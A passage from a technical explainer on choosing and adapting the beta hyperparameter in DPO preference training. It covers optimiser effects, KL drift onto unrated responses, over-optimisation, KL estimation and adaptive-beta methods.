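The location of the KL peak matters more for choosing beta than the fact that there is one. In this sweep, KL falls steadily as beta rises from 0.003 to 0.3, the largest value tested. Kruzhilov gives 0.01 to 0.2 as the standard range for DPO, and within that range lowering beta does allow more drift, as the usual interpretation says. That interpretation fails only when a developer keeps lowering beta past the peak in the hope of a stronger effect.

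The beta at which the peak occurs varies between runs, however. One SGD step changes a pair's margin by about $\eta g^2\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ measures how sensitive the margin is to the parameters. If a change has to exceed a noise level $n$ to make a difference, the tolerance is $\tau=n/(\eta g^2)$. With $n$ and $g$ unchanged, halving the learning rate doubles both the tolerance and the beta at which the peak occurs. A beta sweep at one learning rate is therefore weak evidence of how the same betas would perform at another.

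### Why AdamW hides much of the effect

Most developers train language models with AdamW rather than plain SGD. AdamW divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. If a smaller beta makes every gradient ten times smaller, the estimate shrinks by the same factor and the step stays the same size. RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used for the original DPO experiments, divides in the same way.

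The cancellation is incomplete only because AdamW adds a small constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, to avoid dividing by zero. With $m$ and $v$ for the running averages of the gradient and of its square, both computed without the factor of beta, the step is

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon/\beta}$$

Beta affects the size of the step only when $\epsilon/\beta$ is comparable to $\sqrt{v}$. From his training logs, Kruzhilov estimated that $\epsilon/\beta$ halves the step at the start of training when beta is about $6.5\times10^{-7}$ for Qwen3-4B and $1.1\times10^{-5}$ for a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model. Even the larger value is about 900 times smaller than 0.01. Stronger gradient clipping or a larger $\epsilon$ raises this threshold, but with ordinary settings beta stays well above it.

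His AdamW runs agree with this. On UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses from several models, betas of $10^{-6}$ and below, far smaller than in any published recipe, left the loss near its starting value of 0.693, while the model clearly learned with a beta of 0.001. In another set of runs, with Adam on HelpSteer3, a beta of 0.002 moved the policy more than 0.015 did. Those runs rescaled the loss by a constant factor, but Adam largely cancels this. For AdamW with a beta in the usual range, the evidence supports the common expectation that a smaller beta gives more drift, and the peak that Kruzhilov found with SGD should not be a practical concern.

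Beta still determines which pairs matter most under AdamW, because AdamW does not cancel the differences in weight between pairs. But AdamW partly offsets the overall shrinking of gradients as margins grow, because its running estimate of gradient size shrinks too. An AdamW run can therefore keep changing the policy after an SGD run would have stalled, so the final policy depends more on the length of the run and the learning rate decay.

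Kruzhilov's results come from a single-author preprint. He tested four models of at most 3 to 4 billion parameters, all with LoRA, on three datasets, and each result at the largest betas comes from a single seed. The gradient formula needs no experimental support, but the location of the peak, and the size of the effect in larger models or with all weights trained, need further tests.

### Comparing losses across betas

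Comparing loss curves, the usual last step of a sweep, is misleading for DPO with any optimiser, because the loss depends only on $\beta\Delta$, the product of beta and the margin. A pair with a margin of 100 at a beta of 0.01 has the same loss, 0.313, as a pair with a margin of 50 at a beta of 0.02, although the first policy has moved twice as far.

Kruzhilov observed this coincidence in full training runs on UltraFeedback. He trained Qwen3-4B with SGD at a beta of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and again with beta doubled and the learning rate halved. The table shows averages over four seeds.

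| Epoch | Validation loss, beta = 0.01 | Validation loss, beta = 0.02 | KL per token, beta = 0.01 | KL per token, beta = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.554 | 0.552 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.526 | 0.531 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.521 | 0.522 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

Each SGD step changes the margin in proportion to $\eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, and $\eta\beta$ was the same in both runs. Both slowed down at about the same value of $\beta\Delta$, and therefore at about the same loss, but the run with half the beta needed about twice the margin. Its KL was about three times as high, and in a similar pair of runs on HelpSteer3 the ratio was ten to one. The losses do not always match this closely. On HH-RLHF, a noisier dataset from Anthropic, the validation losses of two matched runs differed by up to 0.03.

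The loss gave no reason to prefer either run, but the model trained with a beta of 0.01, which had drifted further, was clearly worse than the one trained with 0.02. Kruzhilov scored both on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's answers with reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo. After a correction for length, the model trained with 0.02 won 62% of comparisons and the one trained with 0.01 won 49%.

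Comparing losses across runs with different betas can also rank the runs in the wrong order. In the HelpSteer3 sweep, the mean margin was 122 at a beta of 0.002 and 75 at 0.01. A pair with those margins would have a loss of 0.58 in the first run and 0.39 in the second, so the run with the smaller margin would appear to have learned more. As beta approaches zero, the loss approaches 0.693 regardless of what the policy has learned.

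Kruzhilov's remedy is to subtract the starting value from the loss and divide by beta, which gives what he calls the centred-softplus loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_c=\frac{-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)-\log2}{\beta}=\frac1\beta\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_c}{\partial\Delta}=-\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

Neither operation changes which policy minimises the loss. The slope now starts at one half for every beta, so beta controls where a pair saturates and the learning rate alone controls the size of the first updates. Under the same stopping rule, the final margin becomes $\frac1\beta\log\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}$, which always falls as beta rises, with no dead zone and no peak. The two pairs that shared a loss of 0.313 now have losses of −38 and −19, in proportion to their margins. When beta is zero, the loss becomes the straight line $-\Delta/2$, which never saturates. Kruzhilov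 found this setting less stable than any positive beta.

The new loss does not train a better model. With SGD, it gives the same updates as ordinary DPO at a learning rate $1/\beta$ times as large. In eight matched pairs of runs on HelpSteer3, Kruzhilov found no significant difference on AlpacaEval 2 or IFEval, a test of instruction following. With AdamW, where the factor of beta already cancels, the main gain is a more readable loss curve. A developer can get that curve from an ordinary DPO log by subtracting 0.693 from each recorded loss and dividing the result by the run's beta.

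### A joint sweep of beta and the learning rate

Published DPO runs provide starting values for beta and the learning rate. Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 for most tasks and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, batches of 64 and a warm-up of 150 steps. They said they had not meaningfully tuned beta for the summaries. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* settled on a beta of 0.2 and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$. Kruzhilov's AdamW runs on UltraFeedback used learning rates of $5\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. His SGD rates were hundreds of times higher and are not suitable for AdamW.

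The small-model study first compared learning rates at a beta of 0.2, then compared betas at the best learning rate. Tuning the settings one at a time saves runs but can miss a good combination, such as a lower beta with a lower learning rate. The smallest learning rate it tried did best, so an even smaller one might have done better. The task was to decide whether two sentences were paraphrases, with the correct label as the preferred response and the incorrect label as the rejected one. Labels are far shorter than chat responses, and DPO sums log-ratios over tokens, so the best beta for this task may not suit longer text.

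With AdamW, a reasonable first grid is four betas (0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3) at three learning rates ($5\times10^{-7}$, $1.5\times10^{-6}$ and $5\times10^{-6}$). The twelve runs should share their data, batch size, number of epochs, learning-rate schedule and seed. The reference model's log-probabilities don't depend on beta or the learning rate, so they can be computed once and reused for every run. Kruzhilov reports 12.4 hours for an epoch of HelpSteer3 with Qwen3-4B, so twelve one-epoch runs would take about 150 hours.

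Much shorter pilot runs are a poor way to compare betas because they may end while $\beta\Delta$ is still close to zero. At that stage, every pair has a weight near one half, and runs with different betas look nearly the same under AdamW. If the best combination lies on the edge of the grid, the developer should extend the grid in that direction before choosing it. With SGD, it makes sense to change the learning rate in inverse proportion to beta, so that all runs begin with updates of the same size, and then to vary that size separately.

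For each run, the developer should record these settings along with the optimiser's $\epsilon$ and the clipping threshold. At regular intervals, it is worth computing the following on a fixed set of held-out pairs:

- The mean, median and 95th percentile of the margin, before multiplication by beta. The sample code from Rafailov and colleagues returns rewards that already include beta, so margins taken from its output need dividing by it. The mean alone can mislead: at a beta of 0.0025 on HelpSteer3 it was 152, while the median was 87 and the 95th percentile 708.
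- The average of $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, computed for each pair before averaging. A value still near 0.5 at the end means that few pairs have saturated and that beta has had little influence on the run. A value near zero early in training means that most pairs have stopped contributing and that the remaining updates come largely from pairs the policy still orders wrongly.
- The loss, both as logged and after the correction for beta, and the size of the gradient before clipping.

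The final choice should be based on the trained models' responses to held-out prompts. The average length of these responses should also be recorded, because judge models can favour long answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, given a simple prompt, preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Between runs of similar quality, the safer choice is the one with the lower KL to the reference model, estimated from the same responses.

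Small differences between runs aren't reliable until the runs have been repeated. In Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback comparison, the win rate for a single setting had a standard deviation of one to two percentage points across seeds. Retraining the best two or three combinations of beta and learning rate with new seeds takes less compute than searching a finer grid, and it shows more reliably which differences are real.

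## Detecting drift that a fixed beta does not prevent

Beta sets how strongly the objective from which DPO is derived penalises drift from the reference model, but it does not limit drift in an actual run. With finite data, some policies that minimise DPO's loss can be very far from the reference model, whatever the value of beta. Detecting drift toward such a policy requires measurements other than the loss.

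### Probability on responses that nobody rated

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example with one prompt and three possible responses. The reference model writes responses 1 and 2 half the time each and never writes response 3. The dataset contains a single pair, in which response 1 beat response 2. If the policy gives them probabilities $a$ and $b$, the reference probabilities cancel and DPO's loss is

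$$\mathcal{L}=\log\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss is zero whenever $b=0$ and $a$ is positive, however small $a$ is. It is therefore zero for a policy that always writes response 1, and also for one that writes response 1 only 10% of the time and response 3 the other 90%. The second policy has an infinite KL because the reference model never writes response 3. Beta doesn't change the loss in either case, because zero raised to any positive power is zero.

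PPO's objective rules out the second policy. Its optimum multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability. Xu and colleagues prove that the policies PPO can reach with a reward model fitted to the data are a proper subset of those that minimise DPO's loss.

The reference probability of zero makes PPO look safer than it is, because language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero. Suppose instead that the reference probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. PPO's reward model has to score response 3 without having seen a rating for it. If it scores response 3 0.5 higher than response 1, and response 2 far below both, the optimal policy at a beta of 0.1 writes response 3 about 86% of the time. The KL penalty can outweigh a small error in the reward but not a large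 one. DPO's loss does not penalize moving probability to response 3.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that the example needs noiseless labels and an arbitrarily large error in the learned reward. Noisy labels don't remove the problem, however. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, consider a dataset in which response 1 beats response 2 once and loses to it once. The loss is then lowest when the margin is zero. If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, a policy that writes each half the time minimises the loss, but so does one that writes each 5% of the time and response 3 the other 90%. Real datasets leave the policy far more freedom, because they rate only a tiny fraction of the possible responses to a prompt.

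A run may avoid the bad minima. If the model stored a separate score for each response, gradient descent on Xu and colleagues' pair would raise the score of response 1, lower the score of response 2 and leave the score of response 3 unchanged. With reference probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the probability of response 3 would shrink toward zero and the run would approach the good solution. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every response, so an update on two responses also changes the scores of others.

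Small experiments show DPO moving probability to responses outside its preference data. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, and rated only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one unrated response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unrated responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low. Rafailov and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a single preference between two paths through a small tree. DPO moved substantial probability to paths outside the dataset at betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, and repeated runs distributed it differently. Both experiments deliberately use very little data, so they demonstrate the mechanism but can't show how much probability a large language model would misplace.

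### Preferences that always go one way

DPO can also lose control of the margin between two responses that labelers did compare. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a fraction $p$ of people prefer one response to another, the margin at DPO's optimum is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At a beta of 0.1, the margin is 14 when 80% of people agree and 46 when 99% do. When everyone agrees, no finite margin is large enough. Raising beta from 0.1 to 1 divides the finite margins by ten but leaves the infinite one unchanged. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, conclude that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more certain.

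Small samples of people often agree unanimously, even though larger groups rarely do. If 80% of people prefer a response, three independent labels will all favour it 51% of the time. With one label per pair, every preference in the dataset looks certain. The policy is then restrained only by other pairs that pull the shared parameters in a different direction.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO on three responses with one label for each of the three pairs, where one response beat both of the others. They trained a separate score for each response for 18,000 steps and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. DPO put almost all the probability on the winner at every strength of regularisation they tried. Language model training usually stops much earlier, which limits the margin between preferred and rejected responses.

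PPO is less exposed to this problem because its reward model tends to underfit. Fitting perfectly consistent labels would require infinite rewards, but developers regularise the reward model and stop training it while its scores are still finite. If the reward model scores the preferred response higher by 3, the optimal margin at a beta of 0.1 is 30, and a larger beta reduces that margin. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this accidental protection by removing the reward model.

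They propose a different loss, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's sigmoid with a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

IPO gives every pair a finite target for its margin, which is 5 at a beta of 0.1, and penalises margins above it. If the reference model generates two responses equally often and annotators always prefer the same one, IPO's optimal policy generates the preferred response 62% of the time at a beta of 1, while DPO's always generates it.

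IPO does not solve the problem of unrated responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss controls the ratio between the policy's probabilities for two responses, but not how far either probability is from the reference model's. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show in an appendix that if one of three possible responses never appears in the data, infinitely many policies minimise the loss, because it depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the other two.

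### When offline data can bound the KL

Offline training can bound the KL if the reference model gives enough probability to everything the policy might write. Song and colleagues call this condition global coverage. It requires a constant $C$ such that, for every policy under consideration, every prompt and every response,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

Since the KL is an average of the logarithm of this ratio, it cannot exceed $\log C$. The condition holds, for example, if the reference model gives every response a probability of at least $1/C$.

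For real text, this bound is too loose to be useful. It must be at least 347 nats if the policies under consideration include the earlier one that always writes the same 500-token response, since that is the policy's KL. Song and colleagues prove that without global coverage, DPO cannot guarantee good performance and its policy can have an infinite KL. Online RLHF needs coverage only of policies within a limited KL of the reference model, because it can use fresh samples to keep the policy within that limit.

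Their remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), trains on the preference pairs with DPO's loss and uses unlabelled samples from the current policy to control the KL. In their experiments on summarising Reddit posts, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO, as judged by GPT-4, and a lower KL. Like DPO, HyPO needs no reward model, but it has to generate text during training.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, keep training fully offline and change the penalty. Their method, χPO, replaces the logarithm in DPO's loss with

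$$\phi(z)=z+\log z,\qquad z=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This corresponds to an objective with a KL penalty and a chi-squared penalty. Up to constants, the chi-squared penalty averages the ratio $z$ over the policy's responses, whereas the KL penalty averages its logarithm. If the policy makes a response 1,000 times as probable as the reference model does, the logarithm is only 6.9, but the ratio is 1,000. At the optimum, with rewards between 0 and $R$, the ratio is at most about $1+R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ for a KL penalty alone. For $R=1$ and a beta of 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000, ignoring constant factors.

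The stronger penalty gives χPO a guarantee that DPO lacks. The number of preference pairs χPO needs to perform nearly as well as a good policy depends on how well the data cover that one policy, while the number DPO needs depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. Huang and colleagues also show that adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO's loss, a popular alternative, does not provide this guarantee for general models.

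The guarantee rests on two demanding conditions: the responses in the dataset came from the reference model, and the implicit rewards of any two responses, rated or not, differ by no more than a set limit. The second condition excludes policies that put high probability on unrated responses. For example, suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the policy gives them 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90. With a beta of 0.1, the implicit rewards span 0.8 under DPO's logarithm but 5.3 under $\phi$, so a limit of 2 would allow this policy under DPO and exclude it under χPO. The loss is still computed only on rated pairs, however, and no developer can check the limit for every possible response. The best beta also depends on how well the data cover the unknown good policy, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from the data.

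Many datasets do not meet the first condition. The responses in UltraFeedback came from several models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outside developers cannot obtain. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, a method that does not need those probabilities. PEPO splits the dataset into separate parts, trains a small adapter on each with a slightly modified DPO loss, and scores each response by the lowest probability that any of the resulting models gives it, after a correction for each prompt.

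Suppose two models give three responses probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, and of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. Leaving out the correction, the minima are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05, which sum to 0.75 and rescale to 0.80, 0.13 and 0.07. The combined policy favours the response on which the models agree and discounts those that are much more likely under one model than the other. To sample from this policy, PEPO draws a response from one model and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that model's own probability. It accepts 75% of draws here, and fewer when the models disagree more.

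Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee similar to χPO's without assuming knowledge of where the data came from. The proof covers only the tabular setting, in which each prompt and response has its own entry and nothing generalises from one to another. They also report consistent improvements over DPO with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one of 34 billion. Their method requires several models to score each response at generation time, and a practical version approximates the rescaling token by token.

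### Over-optimisation in DPO runs

Stiennon and colleagues found that summaries got worse after too much optimisation against a reward model, an effect known as over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, and optimised policies against the second model.

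DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC (which uses a hinge loss) at seven betas, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each run lasted one epoch on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. At several points during training, they sampled summaries for 256 held-out prompts, estimated the KL and asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare the samples with the summaries in the dataset.

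For all three losses, the win rate first rose with the KL and then fell. Runs with a weak constraint did best after about a quarter of the epoch (roughly 180 steps and 23,000 pairs), shortly after the 150-step warm-up ended. After that, the KL kept rising while the win rate declined. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL values than the larger ones and deteriorated almost immediately. IPO generally kept the KL lower at the same beta, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation.

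A formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the results fairly well. With $d$ for the square root of the KL, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ for constants fitted to the data, it is

$$\text{win rate}\approx d\,(c_1-c_2\log d)$$

The curve peaks where $\log d=c_1/c_2-1$. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for this particular formula. The constants must come from measured runs, so a developer cannot use the formula to predict in advance how much KL is too much.

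The ordinary training metrics did not reveal the decline. With DPO and SLiC, both the loss and the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had little or no relation to the win rate. Barla and colleagues likewise caution against using validation loss to decide when to stop training, because it is only a loose proxy for output quality.

This result is early and limited. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints mean little. The main experiments used one task and one family of models, although additional runs with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data showed the same trend for DPO and SLiC. Kruzhilov's 2026 comparison on UltraFeedback is consistent with this trend, as the run with about three times the KL won fewer comparisons, but it covered only two settings and so can't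 show where quality peaks.

### Estimating the KL during training

The simple estimator of the KL averages the log-ratios of responses sampled from the current policy:

$$k_1=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad y\sim\pi$$

On average it gives the right answer, but individual values vary widely. A second estimator has lower variance when the two models are close. With $\rho=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for the inverse ratio, it is

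$$k_3=\rho-1-\log\rho$$

The last term, $-\log\rho$, is the simple estimator. The added term $\rho-1$ averages to zero over the policy's samples, because $\sum_y\pi(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)=1$ if the policy can produce everything the reference model can. It also tends to cancel the random variation in $-\log\rho$. The resulting estimator, $k_3$, is never negative.

Suppose that at one position in a response, the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, while the reference model's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The true KL is 0.037 nats. The simple estimator returns 0.118 for the first token and −0.693 for the second, while the low-variance estimator returns 0.007 and 0.307. Both average to 0.037, but the standard deviation falls from 0.24 to 0.09, so the second estimator needs about one-seventh as many samples for the same precision.

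This advantage disappears when the low-variance formula is applied to whole responses that have drifted a long way. If a response has a log-ratio of 20, $\rho$ is nearly zero and the formula gives 19. Only rare samples with an enormous $\rho$ make up the missing nat, and a few hundred prompts will probably not include any. It is better to apply the formula to each token and add up the results. By the chain rule, the expected sum equals the KL of the whole response. A developer with access to the full next-token probabilities can compute the exact KL over the vocabulary at each position, which removes the randomness in the choice of that token.

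A practical procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside about 256 prompts that do not appear in the training data, and measure the KL before training starts. It should be zero apart from rounding error. A larger value suggests that the two models are using different weights, prompt formats or tokens.
2. Every 50 to 100 steps, sample one response per prompt from the policy at temperature 1, without restricting the choice to the most likely tokens. Other sampling settings measure a different distribution from the one in the definition of KL.
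3. Compute the log-probability of every response token, including the token that ends the response, under both models with dropout switched off. Save the log-ratio of each token and the length of each response.
4. Record the KL per sequence and per token, and have people or a judge model rate the same responses.

The per-sequence figure is the average, over responses, of the summed token estimates. The per-token figure is the total of those sums divided by the total number of tokens. If one response has 100 tokens and a log-ratio of 20, and another has 900 tokens and a log-ratio of 45, the per-sequence estimate is 32.5 nats and the per-token estimate is 0.065 nats. Averaging the two responses' own per-token rates would give 0.125, so the averaging method has to stay the same throughout the run. Both figures are useful because the per-sequence KL can double when responses simply become twice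 as long.

The estimate should come with a standard error. If the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 15 nats, 256 responses give a standard error of about 0.9 nats, enough to distinguish a KL of 10 nats from 20 but not from 11. The largest individual log-ratios are also worth recording because, as Song and colleagues note, a moderate KL does not rule out extreme ratios. At a KL of 6 nats, a response that the policy writes 10% of the time could be about $e^{60}$ times as probable under the policy as under the reference model.

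Measurements should be most frequent early in the run. One epoch in Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 setup takes about 720 steps, and some runs peaked near step 180, so a single measurement at the end would have missed the peak. Saving a checkpoint at each measurement lets the developer return to the best one.

### Why the reward margin is not a measure of KL

DPO training code usually logs the reward margin, which is beta times the margin $\Delta$. A rising reward margin means that the policy separates the preferred from the rejected responses more strongly. It doesn't measure how far the policy has moved. Three possible policies for the example with reference probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 illustrate this. Response 1 is again preferred and response 2 rejected.

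| Policy's probabilities | Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.68 | −3.89 | 4.6 | 0.62 |
| 0.979999, 0.000001, 0.02 | 0.69 | −13.10 | 13.8 | 0.68 |
| 0.097, 0.001, 0.902 | −1.62 | −6.19 | 4.6 | 3.27 |

From the first policy to the second, the margin triples but the KL hardly changes, because making a rare response even rarer has almost no effect on what the policy writes. The third policy has the same margin as the first, and therefore the same loss at any beta, but its KL is more than five times as high, and most of its output is a response that nobody rated.

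The log-ratio of the preferred response is positive for one of the first and third policies and negative for the other, but the difference between the preferred and rejected log-ratios does not show this. A developer should therefore record the average log-probability of the preferred and the rejected responses separately, on a fixed set of held-out pairs. These averages need no sampling, so they take little compute and can be calculated often.

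In real runs, DPO frequently lowers the probability of both responses. This looks like a failure, since the method is supposed to favour the preferred ones, but Rafailov and colleagues explain why it is normal. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO starts, so those responses resemble samples from the reference model. Averaging their log-ratios then gives approximately

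$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

This is the forward KL with a minus sign, so it is never positive, and it falls as the policy moves away from the reference model. The forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, whereas the KL in the objective averages over the policy's. The forward KL becomes large when the policy stops writing things that the reference model often wrote, even if everything it still writes is ordinary. The two measures can therefore disagree, and a falling log-probability on the dataset can't replace an estimate from fresh samples from the policy.

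In Rafailov and colleagues' runs, the win rate rose at first as the preferred responses became less probable, then fell as their probability declined further. Song and colleagues offer a reason why some decline can help. If neither response in a pair is the best possible one, a model that generalises well can learn from the comparison to write something better than both. Making that better response more probable takes probability from other responses, which can include the preferred one. If the model does not generalise well, DPO can raise the probability of poor responses instead.

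The log-probabilities look the same in both cases, so the developer has to use the sampled responses to decide whether to stop. If the preferred responses become less probable while the KL stays modest and the ratings stay steady or improve, the run can continue. If the KL keeps rising and the ratings fall over several measurements, the developer should stop and return to the checkpoint with the best ratings, even if the loss and the reward margin are still improving.

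## Changing beta or the reference during DPO training

A developer can measure the KL to decide when to stop a DPO run, but measuring it does not change the training itself. Several methods do change the training. Some recompute beta for each batch or pair, one updates the reference model, and one adds a KL penalty on fresh samples. Most of these methods never measure the KL, so they differ from PPO's adaptive controller despite the resemblance.

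### Beta from a batch's margins

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, observed that the best beta depends on the data. They trained Pythia models on two versions of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues. In the original, the two responses in a pair are often close in quality. In the other, a small SFT model wrote the rejected responses, which widened the gap. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate on the original pairs from 42% to 33%, but a higher beta tended to help on the wide-gap pairs.

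Their method can't observe quality directly, so it uses the reward margin $M=\beta_0\Delta$, where $\beta_0$ is the base value of beta, typically 0.1. With $\bar M$ for a batch's mean reward margin, the rule is

$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=\big[1+\alpha(\bar M-M_0)\big]\beta_0,\qquad M_0\leftarrow mM_0+(1-m)\bar M$$

The setting $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly beta responds, and $M_0$ is a moving average of the batch means. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $M_0$ is 1, a batch with a mean of 1.4 gets a beta of 0.12 and one with a mean of 0.6 gets 0.08. The method also discards a fifth of each batch, mostly pairs whose margins lie far from $M_0$, because these may be uninformative or mislabelled. Both steps reuse log-probabilities that DPO computes anyway.

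On HH-RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge, the 2.8-billion-parameter model won 51.5% of comparisons when trained with DPO, 55.2% with only the changing beta added, 53.4% with only the filter added, and 57.1% with both. For the 410-million-parameter model, the filter helped more than the changing beta. When 40% of the pairs had a wide gap, using the same formula to set beta separately for each pair cut DPO's win rate from 29% to 17%, while setting it per batch raised the win rate to 35%.

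Because $M_0$ is a moving average of the reward margins, the rule responds to unusual batches but hardly at all to steady drift. If the mean reward margin climbs steadily from 0 to 2 over 700 steps and $m$ is 0.9, $M_0$ lags by about ten steps, or about 0.03 in margin. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, this lag raises beta by only 1.4%, however far the policy has moved.

β-DPO's rule did not improve recommendation. In *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train language models to pick the next item for a user from one chosen item and several that the user ignored. Their method keeps only the ignored items that the model finds hardest to tell from the chosen one. Adding β-DPO's rule to this selection lowered performance by 0.32%. The team, which includes two people who worked on β-DPO, attributes the drop to the rule being designed for open-ended text.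 It does not account for multiple ignored items or for ignoring an item being weak evidence of dislike. Such a small drop is better evidence that the rule doesn't help here than that it does harm.

Their replacement gives each ignored item its own beta. It uses two gaps in log-likelihood: $\delta_p$, between the chosen item and the hard negative, and $\delta_n$, between the hard negative and the average easy one. With $\gamma$ for the lead that a chosen item should normally have,

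$$\beta=\beta_0\left[1+\alpha\tanh\left(\frac{\delta_p-\delta_n-\gamma}{|\delta_p|+|\delta_n|}\right)\right]$$

The hyperbolic tangent keeps beta between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$ times its base value, so an outlier cannot make beta extremely large or small, which can happen with β-DPO's linear formula.

### A test for each pair

Lee and colleagues also set beta pair by pair, with a method called ε-DPO. It estimates whether a policy trained with a slightly smaller or larger beta would separate the two responses better. Training those extra policies would be far too expensive, but the formula for the optimal policy suggests a substitute. If $\pi^*$ is the optimum at $\beta$, the optimum at $\beta/\lambda$ is proportional to $(\pi^*)^{\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\lambda}$. Lee and colleagues treat the current policy as $\pi^*$ and apply the formula one token at a time, by mixing the logits,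 the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. One training step works as follows:

1. Run the policy and the reference model on a batch of pairs and keep both sets of logits, $f_\theta$ and $f_{\text{ref}}$.
2. Form the logits $(1+\varepsilon)f_\theta-\varepsilon f_{\text{ref}}$, which approximate a policy trained at the smaller beta $\beta/(1+\varepsilon)$, and $(1-\varepsilon)f_\theta+\varepsilon f_{\text{ref}}$, which approximate one trained at the larger beta $\beta/(1-\varepsilon)$.
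3. For each pair, compute the preference logit $z=\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$ under the smaller-beta, current and larger-beta policies.
4. If $z$ falls steadily from the smaller beta to the larger, use the smaller beta for that pair. If it rises steadily, use the larger one. Otherwise, leave beta unchanged.
5. Update the policy with DPO's loss, using each pair's own beta.
6. Take the average of those betas as the starting value for the next batch.

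With a beta of 0.1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the two alternatives are 0.0990 and 0.1010. If 60% of pairs choose the smaller value and 30% the larger, the next batch starts at 0.0997. After 400 such updates, beta would be about 0.03, and the method has no target that would raise it again.

For a small $\varepsilon$, calculus shows what the test responds to:

$$\left.\frac{dz}{d\lambda}\right|_{\lambda=1}=\Delta-(K_w-K_l)$$

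Here $K_w$ is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, summed over the positions in the preferred response, and $K_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The method lowers beta when the margin exceeds $K_w-K_l$ and raises it when the margin is smaller. The rule therefore uses KL terms, but they are computed on the dataset's responses rather than on responses sampled from the policy.

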